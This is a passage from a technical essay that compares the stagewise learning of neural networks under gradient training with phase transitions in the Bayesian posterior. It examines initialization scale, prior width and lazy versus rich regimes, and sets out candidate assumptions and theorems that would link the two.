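If the threshold for detection is 90% of the posterior mass, the three-factor product with s = 0.2 needs less than a third as many samples as the two-factor product, which reverses the order seen in training. At a 50% threshold, the two-factor product needs slightly fewer samples, so the order matches training. This happens because a product of three Gaussian weights is even more likely to be near zero under the prior than a product of two, and at small n this effect outweighs the three-factor product's stronger signal.

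With s₃ = 0.4, the disagreement no longer depends on the threshold. The posterior favours the three-factor product first at both thresholds, but training still takes more than forty times as long to learn it as to learn the two-factor product. Between t ≈ 58 and t ≈ 2,500, the run has learned only the two-factor product. By the 50% criterion, that is never the most likely state of the posterior, which moves from neither product to the three-factor product alone at n ≈ 19, and then to both at n ≈ 45. The example therefore contradicts the set form of the missing theorem as well as the order form.

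This is because the number of factors affects training and the posterior differently. A third factor multiplies the initial gradient on each weight by another 0.001 in training, but in the posterior it only sharpens the prior's peak at zero and leaves the likelihood unchanged.

### When more data speeds up the escape

Sample size can affect escape times in ordinary training too, because the curvature of the training loss depends on the data. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies how two-layer networks find hidden directions in d-dimensional inputs when the number of samples n is proportional to d.

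In one example, the target is the square of the input's component along a single hidden direction. Gradient descent can't find that direction in a fixed number of steps as d grows. Once the gradient is small, progress depends on whether the Hessian has an eigenvector with negative curvature that points partly towards the hidden direction. For a single neuron with GELU activation, such an eigenvector appears only when n/d is above about 6. Just above this threshold, the gap between its eigenvalue and the rest of the spectrum is small, and learning takes longer.

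In the same example, a different algorithm, which extracts the direction from an eigenvector of a suitable matrix, succeeds from n/d = 0.5. The sample size needed to recover the direction can therefore be at least twelve times smaller than the one this network needs. Montanari and Wang prove when the negative curvature appears after a fixed number of steps. Their simulations support the hypothesis that this curvature then drives the later learning, but they do not prove it.

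The escape here depends on n through the Hessian at the point training has reached. A rule that converts training time into posterior sample size would also need that Hessian.

### If the free energy predicts only the order

Proponents can answer that they never claimed to predict escape times. Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis pairs transitions but doesn't specify how long a run takes to make one. Levine states the open problem for deep linear networks in a similar way, under the name "Opposing staircases", asking whether some measure of degeneracy steps up as the loss steps down from saddle to saddle. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses the same image for falling regret and a rising LLC estimate.

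This is a fair reply to anyone who faults the free energy for not predicting the length of a plateau, but it doesn't defend predictions of the order in which parts of a network learn. When separate parts are at the same saddle, the one with the shortest escape time learns first. Predicting the order therefore requires knowing which escape time is shorter, though not their exact values. In the counterexample, which one is shorter depends on the number of factors.

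The counterexample is consistent with the weaker claim of the staircase picture, that at each step the loss falls and the number of learned products rises. This is true whichever product the network learns first, so it can't be used to determine which of the two orders occurred.

The measure of degeneracy is also unsettled, since saddles have no LLC. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent at which the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks with ε. In the two-weight network, the loss near the origin differs from its value there by about s·ab. The weights that qualify satisfy |ab| < ε/s and cover an area of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solution it is ½. At least in this example, then, the candidate falls when the network learns, whereas the second half of the staircase requires it to rise.

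Predicting the order is safest when the parts of the network differ only in signal strength, as in the earlier four-weight network. The deep linear networks in Levine's problem come close to this case when their inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because every signal passes through the same number of layers.

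## Whether initialization scale has a counterpart in sample size

Even in the four-weight network, whose parts differ only in signal strength, the times of the two drops depend on the initialization scale α. The formula (1/2s) ln((s − α²)/α²) gives the half-way times below. The last column shows how long the loss stays level between the drops, measured from when the stronger product reaches 90% of its target to when the weaker one reaches 10%.

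| α | Half-way time, s = 1 | Half-way time, s = 0.5 | Level stretch between the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | none, the two rises overlap |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The posterior at any given n is the same in every row, because α doesn't appear in it.

The delay is logarithmic in α, so dividing α by 1,000 adds only about 6.9/s to the half-way time. The length of each drop doesn't depend on α. Going from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time for s = 1 and 4.4 for s = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the weaker product starts to rise before the stronger one has finished, so the loss falls without a plateau between the two drops.

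No single conversion from training time to sample size fits all three rows. In the posterior, the stronger product passes half its target at n ≈ 3 and the weaker one at n ≈ 7. In training, the weaker product does so at time 13.1 when α = 10⁻³, which would have to correspond to n ≈ 7, and the stronger one at time 13.8 when α = 10⁻⁶, which would have to correspond to n ≈ 3. So n would have to fall as time passes. Dividing time by ln(1/α), as in Pesme and Flammarion's limit theorem, removes most of the disagreement. The stronger product then reaches half its target at 1.0 in every row, and the weaker one at 1.7, 1.9 and 1.95. After this rescaling, a small α has little effect beyond setting the unit of time. But the rescaling is specific to products of two weights, since with three weights the delay grows like 1/α.

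### Large weights remove the stages

To isolate the effect of size, start the two-weight network at a = A and b = 0. The output is zero for every A, so all runs begin with the same function and the same loss. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, as *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* shows, and the product u = ab therefore obeys

du/dt = √(A⁴ + 4u²) (s − u).

If A is small, the square root is soon close to 2u, which gives the earlier S-shaped curve. If A² is much larger than s, the root stays close to A², and u approaches s exponentially, without a plateau. Integrating the equation gives these half-way times:

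| A | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

At A = 3 the network learns both strengths at the same time, so there is no sequence of stages to compare with the posterior. While it learns s = 1, a rises only from 3 to 3.02 and b goes from 0 to 0.33, so the network behaves as if a were a constant and b its only weight.

This is an example of the lazy regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as training with a fixed internal representation, so the network acts like a kernel machine, a linear model on features chosen in advance. In the opposite regime, called rich or feature-learning, the representation adapts to the task. For larger linear networks, *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives an exact solution that changes from S-shaped to exponential as the imbalance between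 the layers grows.

The scale can also change what the network learns. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows that it controls the transition between the two regimes and affects how well the network generalizes. For example, a diagonal linear network with coefficients c₁ and c₂ exactly fits a single observation with inputs 1 and 0.5 and target 1 whenever c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1. Training from large weights that initially give zero output leads to (0.8, 0.4), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. Training from very small weights leads to (1, 0), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. The posterior given this observation is the same in both cases, so changing how training time is measured can't account for the difference.

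### Where the boundary lies

The transition between the regimes is gradual. In simulations of linear networks and linear self-attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus shorten as the random starting weights get larger. At intermediate scales the plateaus are less pronounced, but the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

It also depends on more than one scale. In a two-layer model, *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) places the lazy regime where a feature-learning parameter γ₀ is far below a threshold proportional to

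√(σ_w²(2σ_w² + σ_a²)),

where σ_w and σ_a are the starting scales of the first and second layers. With σ_a = 1, reducing σ_w from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold about seventeenfold, so the same γ₀ can be lazy in one network and not in the other. The scale of the output matters too. According to the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling it down promotes feature learning even in networks of finite width.

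A run that starts in the lazy regime can later leave it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that when SGD trains on randomly perturbed labels, the first-layer weights gradually shrink. With high probability, all the neurons of a wide network leave the lazy regime within O(1/η²) steps, where η is the learning rate. Larsson's drift along a set of minima takes the same order of time.

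In larger networks, the evidence is mixed. *Context Staircase* (2026) finds that with small initialization, token embeddings (the vectors that represent words or word fragments) first reflect simple label statistics and later more complex relations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports only slightly stronger weight alignment at smaller initialization scales.

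*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a smaller initialization scale lowered validation loss by about 0.05 in language models with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The paper attributes the shrinking benefit to layer normalization, which masks differences in scale, and to a stronger tendency of attention to concentrate on the first token. Removing both restored the benefit. The nominal scale of the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate which regime a modern transformer is in.

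### Lazy solutions in the posterior

The Bayesian account might be able to include the lazy regime if we treat lazy and rich solutions as two phases. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) calculate LLCs for both in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their network has K hidden units with quadratic activation and learns addition modulo a prime p. It first memorizes the training examples and much later begins to generalize, a delay known as grokking. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC.

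Their formulas don't give that ranking. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the lazy memorizing solution has an LLC of at most pK/2 = 27,136, while the generic feature-learning solution has K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the lazy formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The feature-learning value would also be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units, and would fall below the lazy bound with fewer than about 344. In their experiments, the estimated LLC did fall as the network began to generalize. Cullen and colleagues don't identify sample size with training time, and they leave the timing of the transition to the optimization dynamics.

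### Two separate controls in a solvable model

Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, vary the training-set size and the initialization scale in the same model. The network maps an input x to UᵀUx and learns to reproduce x. It has p inputs and n hidden units, and it is trained on m samples from starting weights of variance σ². They classify its learning regimes by which terms dominate the Taylor expansion of the loss at the start of training. The classification depends on three independent quantities, p/m, nσ² and p/n, so the sample size and the initialization scale enter it separately.

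When n is much larger than p, they prove that the learned strength of a data direction with variance v in the training set approaches

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)e^(−4vt)), where ρ = nσ².

For ρ below ½, the half-way time is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)/(4v). Changing the initialization multiplies all the half-way times by the same factor, while changing the sample size changes the variances v and hence the ratios between the times. If the inputs are Gaussian with equal true variances, v ranges from about 0.81 to 1.21 with 100 samples per input dimension, so the slowest direction takes about 1.5 times as long as the fastest. With four samples per input dimension, v ranges from about 0.25 to 2.25, and the slowest direction takes about nine times as long.

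### The width of the prior

The closest Bayesian counterpart to α is the width σ of a Gaussian prior, since both describe how large the weights are before the network sees any data. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) takes its prior from the choice of initialization. The strongest support for the comparison is an experimental result from Li and Sompolinsky (2021). According to *When narrower is better* (2024), they found that the posterior describes the networks that gradient descent with early stopping produces from random starts, if the prior variance corresponds to the initialization variance. Their result applies to the networks at the end of training, not to the stages they pass through.

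In Langevin training, however, weight decay sets the prior's width. Weight decay is a force that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With strength δ and temperature T, the prior variance is T/δ, and the stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting weights at all. Lavie and colleagues show what remains when the noise goes to zero and the prior variance shrinks in proportion, namely gradient flow with weight decay. In the two-weight network with equal weights, this is

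du/dt = 2u(s − δ − u).

Weight decay reduces both the growth rate and the final value, whereas α determines how far the product has to grow. If δ is larger than s, the network never learns the signal, whatever α is.

The sample size at which the posterior detects s still provides a test of the comparison. If the prior is wide, only the noise in the data limits detection. The mean of n observations has a standard error of 1/√n, so detection requires n of order 1/s². Halving s quadruples the required sample size but only about doubles the training time.

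If the prior is narrow, with σ² much smaller than s, the data are already precise when the posterior mode leaves zero, which happens at n = 1/(sσ²), as before. Halving s now doubles this sample size, just as it doubles the training time. But the sample size depends on σ as a power law, while the training time depends on α logarithmically. For s = 1, reducing σ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises the sample size from a million to a trillion, while the same change in α raises the half-way time from 6.9 to 13.8.

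One can force n to roughly equal t by setting σ² = 1/ln(1/α). Making the starting weights 10⁹⁷ times smaller, from α = 10⁻³ to α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would then correspond to narrowing the prior by a factor of about six, from σ ≈ 0.38 to σ ≈ 0.066.

This rule also fails for a product of three weights. With α = 10⁻³ and s = 1, training takes about 1,000 units of time. The posterior density at weights whose product is half the target exceeds the density at the origin once n passes about 2.5/(σ²s^(4/3)), which is about 17 under the rule. No single prior width converts n into t for a network that contains both kinds of product.

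### A fixed prior fades, but α does not

The width of a fixed prior affects a phase's free energy only through terms that don't grow with n. For a Gaussian prior of width σ, these are |w*|²/(2σ²) and a normalizing term that is the same for every phase. In the toy model of superposition, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the constant difference between the 5-gon and the 6-gon from 2.75 to 11.0. The crossing equation puts the transition near n = 1,040 instead of 601. At n = 1,000,000, the constant hardly matters because the difference in the loss term is about 20,550.

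α has the opposite effect on training. A smaller α delays later stages more than earlier ones. Dividing α by 1,000 delays a signal of strength 1 by 6.9 units of time, but a signal of strength 0.01 by 690.

The prior could play a larger role if its width changed. Chen and colleagues mention transitions in which the posterior jumps as a parameter of the prior varies, but leave them aside. In the two-weight network with n fixed, widening a narrow prior moves the posterior mode away from zero once σ² exceeds 1/(ns), so stronger signals appear first, as they do in training. But this doesn't supply the missing time variable, because neither the prior width nor α changes during an ordinary run.

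### The direction of the initial weights

Two starting points of the same size can also lead to different runs. In the two-weight network, a run ends at two positive weights if it starts with a + b > 0 and at two negative weights if it starts with a + b < 0. A run that starts exactly on the line a = −b goes to the saddle and stays there. Under a symmetric prior, the posterior has equal mass on both signs at every n.

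A start close to that line has the same effect as a much smaller α. In the four-weight network with α = 10⁻³, the stronger pair is learned last if its growing component (along a = b) is about 500 times smaller than α and the other pair starts balanced. If the direction is random, this happens in about one run in 800. With α = 0.1, a fivefold reduction is enough, and it happens in about 13% of runs. The order of learning is therefore less reliable at large starting scales, even while some order remains.

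In larger networks, the direction of the initial weights can determine whether training has stages. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small perturbation. The loss first dropped exponentially, without an initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and sudden drops. Training from large weights in random directions generally has no such stages. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the stages depend on how far the initial weights are from the sets of weights on which the network acts as if it had few units, and a single number α doesn't measure that distance.

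The direction of the initial weights can also reduce the number of samples needed. Declèves and colleagues show that fine-tuning a diagonal network from nearly balanced weights favours solutions that reuse the pretrained features. New features are penalized in proportion to the size of their coefficients, while inherited features that keep their sign are not penalized. Suppose k of d features matter and pretraining has found all but m of them, with the correct signs and no irrelevant ones. Without noise, on the order of k + m log d samples are enough to recover the target exactly. For d = 10,000 and k = 50, the expression gives about 96 if five features are missing and 510 if all are. In Bayesian terms, such a start acts like a prior that favours certain features. It changes how many samples the network needs, but it doesn't make training time equivalent to sample size.

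### What the starting point does to a comparison

With α = 0.1, the four-weight network's loss falls in one continuous drop, which could suggest that training skips the posterior's middle phase. With α = 10⁻³, the middle phase appears as a plateau. The length of the experiment also matters. At t = 20, a run with α = 10⁻³ has learned both products, while a run with α = 10⁻⁶ has learned only one. Each of these results could be taken as evidence for or against a link, although the data and the posterior are the same in every run.

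The experiments on the toy model of superposition used chosen starting points. A stricter test would use ordinary random starts over a wide range of α and fix the prior in advance. Otherwise the researcher could adjust α until the plateaus appear and the prior's σ until the crossings fall in the right place.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) varied the starting scale of both layers together in a network that learns to sort lists. At very small scales, about half the runs learned a two-stage algorithm that also works on longer lists, and half learned a single-stage algorithm that doesn't. At very large scales, nearly all runs learned the single-stage algorithm. In between, the proportions changed unpredictably from one scale to the next. For a given prior and data set, the posterior gives the two algorithms one fixed ratio of masses,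 which can't match the results at both small and large scales. To match both, the prior would have to change with the starting scale. Researchers could test this by sampling the posterior under priors of different widths.

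## Which assumptions would be enough for a theorem

Deep linear networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance learn their signals in order of strength, so they are a natural place to look for a theorem. Levine poses the open problem "Opposing staircases" for these networks. The weights start small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the data. Gradient flow then takes the network past a series of saddles, and at the kth saddle the network has learned only the k strongest signals.

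Levine asks for a local measure of degeneracy that makes sense at the kth saddle, and for its value in the deep linear network. This measure should be the quantity that controls Bayesian generalization error, which Watanabe's theorem puts at about λ/n on average. The task is then to prove or refute that the measure increases from saddle to saddle as the loss falls. A proof would not establish even the set form of the missing theorem, because a sequence of phases with falling loss and rising λ can include a phase that never dominates the posterior.

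As a first check, Levine proposes running the LLC estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase. One can predict the outcome for four copies of the two-weight network, with the strengths 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 that Levine uses as an illustration. Let q = nβs/γ, which compares a signal's curvature with the spring that holds the sampler in place. In the quadratic approximation, a learned signal adds q/(1 + 2q) to the estimate, and an unlearned one adds −q²/(1 − q²) if q is below 1. For nβ/γ = ½ this gives:

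| Signals learned | Loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.96 |

The estimates rise only because each learned signal removes a downhill direction, which had counted as negative complexity. They would rise with any spring strong enough to hold the sampler. The correct LLC at the end is 2. A stepwise rise in this check would therefore be weak evidence for the conjecture.

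A theorem that also involves sample sizes needs further assumptions. Each of the five candidates below addresses one of the gaps between training and the posterior.

### Runs equilibrate within a phase before leaving it

If a run stays in a phase long enough for its entry point to stop mattering, its later behaviour depends only on the phase. The posterior restricted to that phase can then replace the run's exact position, which would narrow the gap between the trajectory, a moving point, and the posterior, a distribution.

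Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, prove a result of this kind for Langevin dynamics at low temperature T. When the minima form a single smooth, closed surface, such as a sphere, the process reaches equilibrium in a time of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. Moving between separate minima typically takes a time exponential in 1/T, which is much longer when T is small.

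The theorem requires the loss to grow at least quadratically with distance from its minima, and any other critical points to be local maxima. All the minima then have the same LLC, so the theorem doesn't cover crossing lines of minima such as those of a²b². It also doesn't cover the two-weight network, which has a saddle and an unbounded curve of minima.

Saddles are a more basic obstacle. In the two-weight network, a run approaches the saddle at the origin along the direction in which the loss curves up and leaves along the direction in which it curves down, both at rate s. It has no time to equilibrate, so its position when it leaves still depends on its starting weights. The equilibration assumption can therefore hold only for plateaus near minima.

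It also requires suitable noise, which minibatches don't generally produce. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction of the network's output. Adding random errors to the labels produces this kind of noise when the variance of those errors is much larger than the squared prediction error.

### No high barrier stands before the next phase

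Training runs, unlike posterior mass, have to cross the space between phases. They could still make the same transitions as the posterior if there were always a low-loss path from each phase to the next.

Some evidence supports this in large networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews experiments that found paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained solutions. It also describes Nguyen's theorem that, in sufficiently overparameterized networks with piecewise-linear activations, the weights at or below any given loss level form one connected set. A path therefore leads from any point to a global minimum without the loss ever exceeding its starting value. Under weak assumptions, every local minimum of a deep linear network is also global (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*).

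However, these results remove too much, because an early stage with no region of higher loss around it isn't a separate local minimum, and the free energy formula no longer applies to it in the usual way. A theorem about competing minima needs barriers that exist but are low. Langevin dynamics at temperature 1/n takes time of order e^(nh) to cross a barrier of height h. For the crossing time to grow only as a power of n, h must be of order (log n)/n, which is about 0.011 at n = 601, where the 5-gon gives way to the 6-gon.

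Chehab, Korba and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics*, show what happens without the assumption. They start from a standard Gaussian and aim for an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, one centred at 0 and one at m. The intermediate distributions are proportional to

(starting density)^(1−θ) × (target density)^θ,

which is also the form of a posterior whose sample size grows in proportion to θ. However one divides the time among these distributions, the total needed grows at least like e^(m²/64). For m = 40, bringing the total variation error below 0.01 takes at least 180 million units of time.

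Chehab and colleagues also give an example in which the target has no severe bottleneck but the intermediate distributions do. The assumption of low barriers therefore has to hold along the whole sequence, not just at the final sample size.

### Escape rates have the same order as −ΔL/Δλ

With equal constants, two phases cross where n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. The posterior therefore moves from a dominant phase to the phase with the largest ratio −ΔL/Δλ. Training would do the same if the fastest exit from each phase were also the one with the largest ratio.

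Assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion, but in some networks one can derive it. If every signal passes through the same number of layers, a stronger signal gives both a faster escape and a larger reduction in loss for the same complexity. Corlouer and colleagues found that this order also holds under minibatch noise in deep linear networks. It fails when one signal passes through two factors and another through three, as the earlier counterexample showed.

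In the toy model of superposition, the ratio is 0.0137 for a move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon (0.02055/1.5) and 0.0046 for a move from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon (0.00694/1.5). If the assumption held, runs would leave the 5-gon mainly for the 6-gon, but Chen and colleagues saw them leave only for the 5+-gon.

The landscape suggests why. At the 5-gon, the sixth output is off for every input. Suppose its arrow is zero and its bias b is negative. Raising b to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and raising it further changes the loss by b² − b/6, which falls until b = 1/12. This point is the 5+-gon, so the path to it has no barrier. Nobody has published the height of the barrier to the 6-gon, and the ratio −ΔL/Δλ contains no information about it.

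### The run starts from small weights or from the prior

The posterior doesn't depend on the initialization scale α, so a theorem has to fix α or remove it. Pesme and Flammarion's theorem takes α to zero, after which α affects only the unit of time. Martin and colleagues have a similar limit for full weight matrices, where the run reaches exact critical points of the loss, each built from a subset of the target's singular directions. At larger α, the stages merge, leaving no plateau to compare with a phase.

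The other option is to draw the starting weights from the prior, which is the posterior at n = 0. The distribution of the weights then matches the posterior at the start, and the remaining task is to keep the two matched.

These two versions of the assumption usually conflict. A standard Gaussian prior produces weights of ordinary size, and many networks that start from such weights learn without separate stages. Only a narrow prior satisfies both versions.

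### Complexity has a definition at saddles

The crossing equation requires a value of λ for every stage, but the LLC doesn't exist at a saddle. As before, Levine's candidate for λ there is the volume exponent of the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

That exponent can't form a staircase. Deep linear networks have no local maxima, so the loss takes both higher and lower values near any saddle, and a surface of weights with exactly the saddle's loss separates the higher values from the lower ones. The weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's include a layer around this surface. The layer's volume is at least of order ε, so the exponent is at most 1 however much the network has learned. For four copies of the two-weight network, the exponent is 1 at each of the four saddles and 2 at the solution.

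The exponent based on changes in the network's outputs works better. It is the learning coefficient the model would have if the saddle's function were the true one. *Dimension and RLCT for deep linear networks* (2024) studies these coefficients, which algebraic geometry calls real log canonical thresholds. For two layers of 4 × 4 matrices, the standard formula gives 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8 as the rank rises from 0 to 4, and the multiplicity falls from 2 to 1 in the last step. For square matrices of any size, the formula's value never decreases with rank. With this definition, the opposing staircase does climb in two-layer networks of this shape. But this coefficient still doesn't govern posterior mass around the saddle.

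A third definition uses narrower networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that the best solution of a narrow network often becomes a saddle of a wider one. In the narrow network, that solution is a minimum and has an ordinary LLC. If the prior gives some probability to each width, the free energy formula applies to every stage under its usual conditions.

In a network built from copies of the two-weight network, a model with k active pairs has λ = k/2. Adding a pair of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2 and raises λ by ½, so with equal constants the posterior starts to favor including it when ns² = log n. That threshold is near n = 120 for s = 0.2 and near n = 647 for s = 0.1. This requires a different Bayesian model, because a continuous prior on the wide network gives the narrow ones zero probability.

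### A theorem for Langevin dynamics that follows the posterior

The assumptions combine into two quite different theorems. One concerns Langevin dynamics whose target changes while it runs:

dw = −∇(n(t)L(w) − log φ(w)) dt + √2 dB.

The starting weights come from the prior φ, and n(t) rises from 0 to N over time T. The candidate theorem is that, if n(t) rises slowly enough, the distribution of w at every time t is close to the posterior p at sample size n(t).

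Guo, Tao and Chen (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-log-concave Sampling*, have already proved the essential inequality. Take the path of posteriors and give it a clock θ that runs from 0 to 1. Its action A is the integral over θ of its squared speed in the Wasserstein geometry, which measures how far mass has to move. Guo and colleagues show that the final distribution is within A/(4T) of the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their argument has three steps:

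1. Find the velocity field v that carries each posterior into the next, with the least movement of mass.
2. Add v to the drift. This gives a reference process whose distribution is exactly the right posterior at every moment.
3. Compare the two processes with Girsanov's theorem, a formula for how much a change in drift alters the distribution of random paths. The divergence is a quarter of the integrated mean square of v. Running the path T times more slowly divides v by T, so the integral is A/T.

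Stopping the same comparison early gives the same bound at every intermediate time. If the bound is 0.005 and a phase holds 95% of the posterior mass at n(t), a run is in that phase at time t with probability at least 0.90. Because the schedule n(t) is fixed in advance, the set, order and timing forms all hold with high probability at any chosen time.

Following the posterior within one well takes little time. For example, with the loss ½(w − 1)² and a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior's mean and standard deviation each move by at most 1 as n grows without limit, so the whole path has length at most 2. At constant speed its action is at most 4, and T = 200 is enough for a divergence of 0.005, whatever the final sample size. *Online Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Lee and Mangoubi, 2019) gives a practical counterpart for posteriors with a single peak. Under mild conditions,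 its algorithm tracks the posterior over T rounds of incoming data, with computation per round that grows only as a power of log T.

Transitions between separated wells require a large action. In one dimension, the velocity at a point is the mass that must pass it per unit time, divided by the density there. At the top of a barrier of height h, the density is smaller by a factor of about e^(−nh), so the action grows like e^(nh). A barrier of 0.05 at n = 601 contributes a factor of about 10¹³. The low-barrier assumption keeps the action from becoming too large, and fast equilibration within phases helps for the same reason.

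The schedule n(t) keeps the run at each sample size until even the slow moves have happened, so the theorem doesn't require escape rates in a special order. It also doesn't require an LLC at saddles, because it compares whole distributions. But ordinary training has a fixed data set and no such schedule, so the theorem would describe a different algorithm unless the noise in training happened to fall at the required rate.

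### Logarithmic cooling and real training

Raising n in Langevin dynamics is the same as lowering the temperature, up to the prior. Simulated annealing is an optimization method that lowers the temperature slowly, and *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (Tang and Zhou, 2021) reviews the classical result on when it succeeds. Let the temperature at time t be E/ln t, and let E* be the critical depth, roughly the largest climb on the way from any local minimum to the global one. The process finds the global minimum with probability approaching 1 if E is greater than E*, but some probability of failure always remains if E is smaller.

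The threshold follows from Arrhenius' law. At temperature E/ln t, the rate of crossing the critical barrier is about

e^(−E* ln t/E) = t^(−E*/E).

If E is less than E*, this has a finite integral over all future time, so a run may never cross. If E is greater than E*, the integral is infinite and the run eventually crosses.

In terms of sample size, the schedule is n(t) = (ln t)/E, so reaching n takes time e^(nE), and doubling n squares the time required. If the temperature is to fall to a tenth of its value at time 10⁵, the schedule must run until time 10⁵⁰, but practical schedules often make a cut that large within one run. Momentum doesn't remove the limit, because *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) proves that Langevin dynamics with momentum also fails to converge when the cooling is too fast.

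The runs that Chen and colleagues started at a 4-gon took 225,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005, which is 1,125 units of gradient-flow time. If the critical depth were 0.05, a logarithmic schedule would have reached n ≈ 140 by then, short of the crossing at 601. It would have reached 601 only if the depth were below about 0.012.

Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, estimate that annealing takes about exp(E log(1/δ)/ε) units of time to end within ε of the lowest loss, except with probability δ. For E = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3 million units for ε = 0.01 and 10⁶⁵ for ε = 0.001. They recommend exploring at a fixed temperature and then switching the noise off, after which reaching accuracy ε takes only on the order of log(1/ε) units of time. This is closer to how people train networks, but it no longer follows the sequence of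 equilibria that the theorem is about.

The classical theorems also leave out the cases that singular learning theory covers. Tang and Zhou assume that every critical point has an invertible Hessian, so there are no degenerate minima. Their bound on the constant in the convergence rate grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### A theorem for order in modes of equal depth

The other theorem gives up noise and slow cooling and asks only for the right order. Take K independent pairs of weights with the loss

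L = ½ Σ (s_i − a_i b_i)², where s₁ > s₂ > … > s_K > 0.

All weights start at the same value α > 0 and have the same Gaussian prior. A pair counts as learned once its product u_i = a_i b_i exceeds a cutoff c between α² and s_K. The claim is that training and the posterior both add the pairs from strongest to weakest.

During training, each product follows du_i/dt = 2u_i(s_i − u_i) from the same starting value. The right side is larger for a larger s_i, so of any two products, the one with the larger s_i is larger at every later time. The learned pairs are therefore always the k strongest, for some k. When α is small, the network learns pair i at about t = ln(1/α)/s_i and pauses near each intermediate saddle.

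For the posterior, suppose that the observations of each product average exactly to its target. The posterior density of u_i is then proportional to

g(u) exp(n s_i u − nu²/2),

where g is the prior density of a product and is the same for every pair. Divide the density for a stronger pair by the density for a weaker one. The result is proportional to exp(n(s_i − s_j)u), which increases with u, so at every n > 0 the stronger product is more likely to exceed c. The pairs are independent, so the most probable combination consists of those whose probability of being learned is above one half. These are again always the k strongest.

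At n = 0 no pair qualifies, because the prior is symmetric around zero, and at large n every pair does. When pair k first reaches probability one half, pair k + 1 is still below it. Each of the K + 1 combinations, from no pairs to all K, is therefore the most probable one at some n.

This gives the set and order forms for phases defined by the cutoff. The proof doesn't use the LLC or any free energy formula, and it also works for products of N weights, for which du/dt = N u^(2−2/N)(s − u). It fails if the depths differ, because the pairs then have different growth laws and prior densities. It also fails if the inputs are correlated, because the pairs are then no longer independent.

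The assumption about exact averages matters in practice. With σ = 1 and strengths of 1 and 0.5, the posterior detects the stronger signal at n ≈ 3, when each average still has a standard error of 0.58, so the order could easily be reversed on a real data set. A narrower prior delays detection until the averages are reliable. Levine's strengths differ by only 0.05. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two averages to a quarter of that gap requires n = 12,800, and detection comes that late only if σ is about 0.009.

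Narrow priors bring the timing form within reach too. Let σ go to zero while ν = nσ² stays fixed. The posterior then concentrates where each product equals the larger of s_i − 1/ν and zero, so pair i is active exactly when ν > 1/s_i. In training with α going to zero, pair i is active exactly when t/ln(1/α) > 1/s_i. The single rule

n = t/(σ² ln(1/α))

therefore matches the active pairs for all strengths at once.

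The same rule works for full two-layer linear networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The singular values of the posterior mode are those of the target minus 1/(nσ²), with negative results set to zero, and a theorem by Martin and colleagues gives the threshold for training. With three factors, n has to grow like t^(4/3), but a single rule still works for every strength.

This is a real but limited match in timing. At ν = 1.5, a pair with s = 1 has a product of 0.33 in the posterior and 1 in training, so only the lists of active pairs agree. The prior also has to narrow as n grows, which takes the result outside Watanabe's theory. The match comes from solving the two processes separately, so it doesn't provide a mechanism that would carry over to other networks.

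### Experiments on known phases

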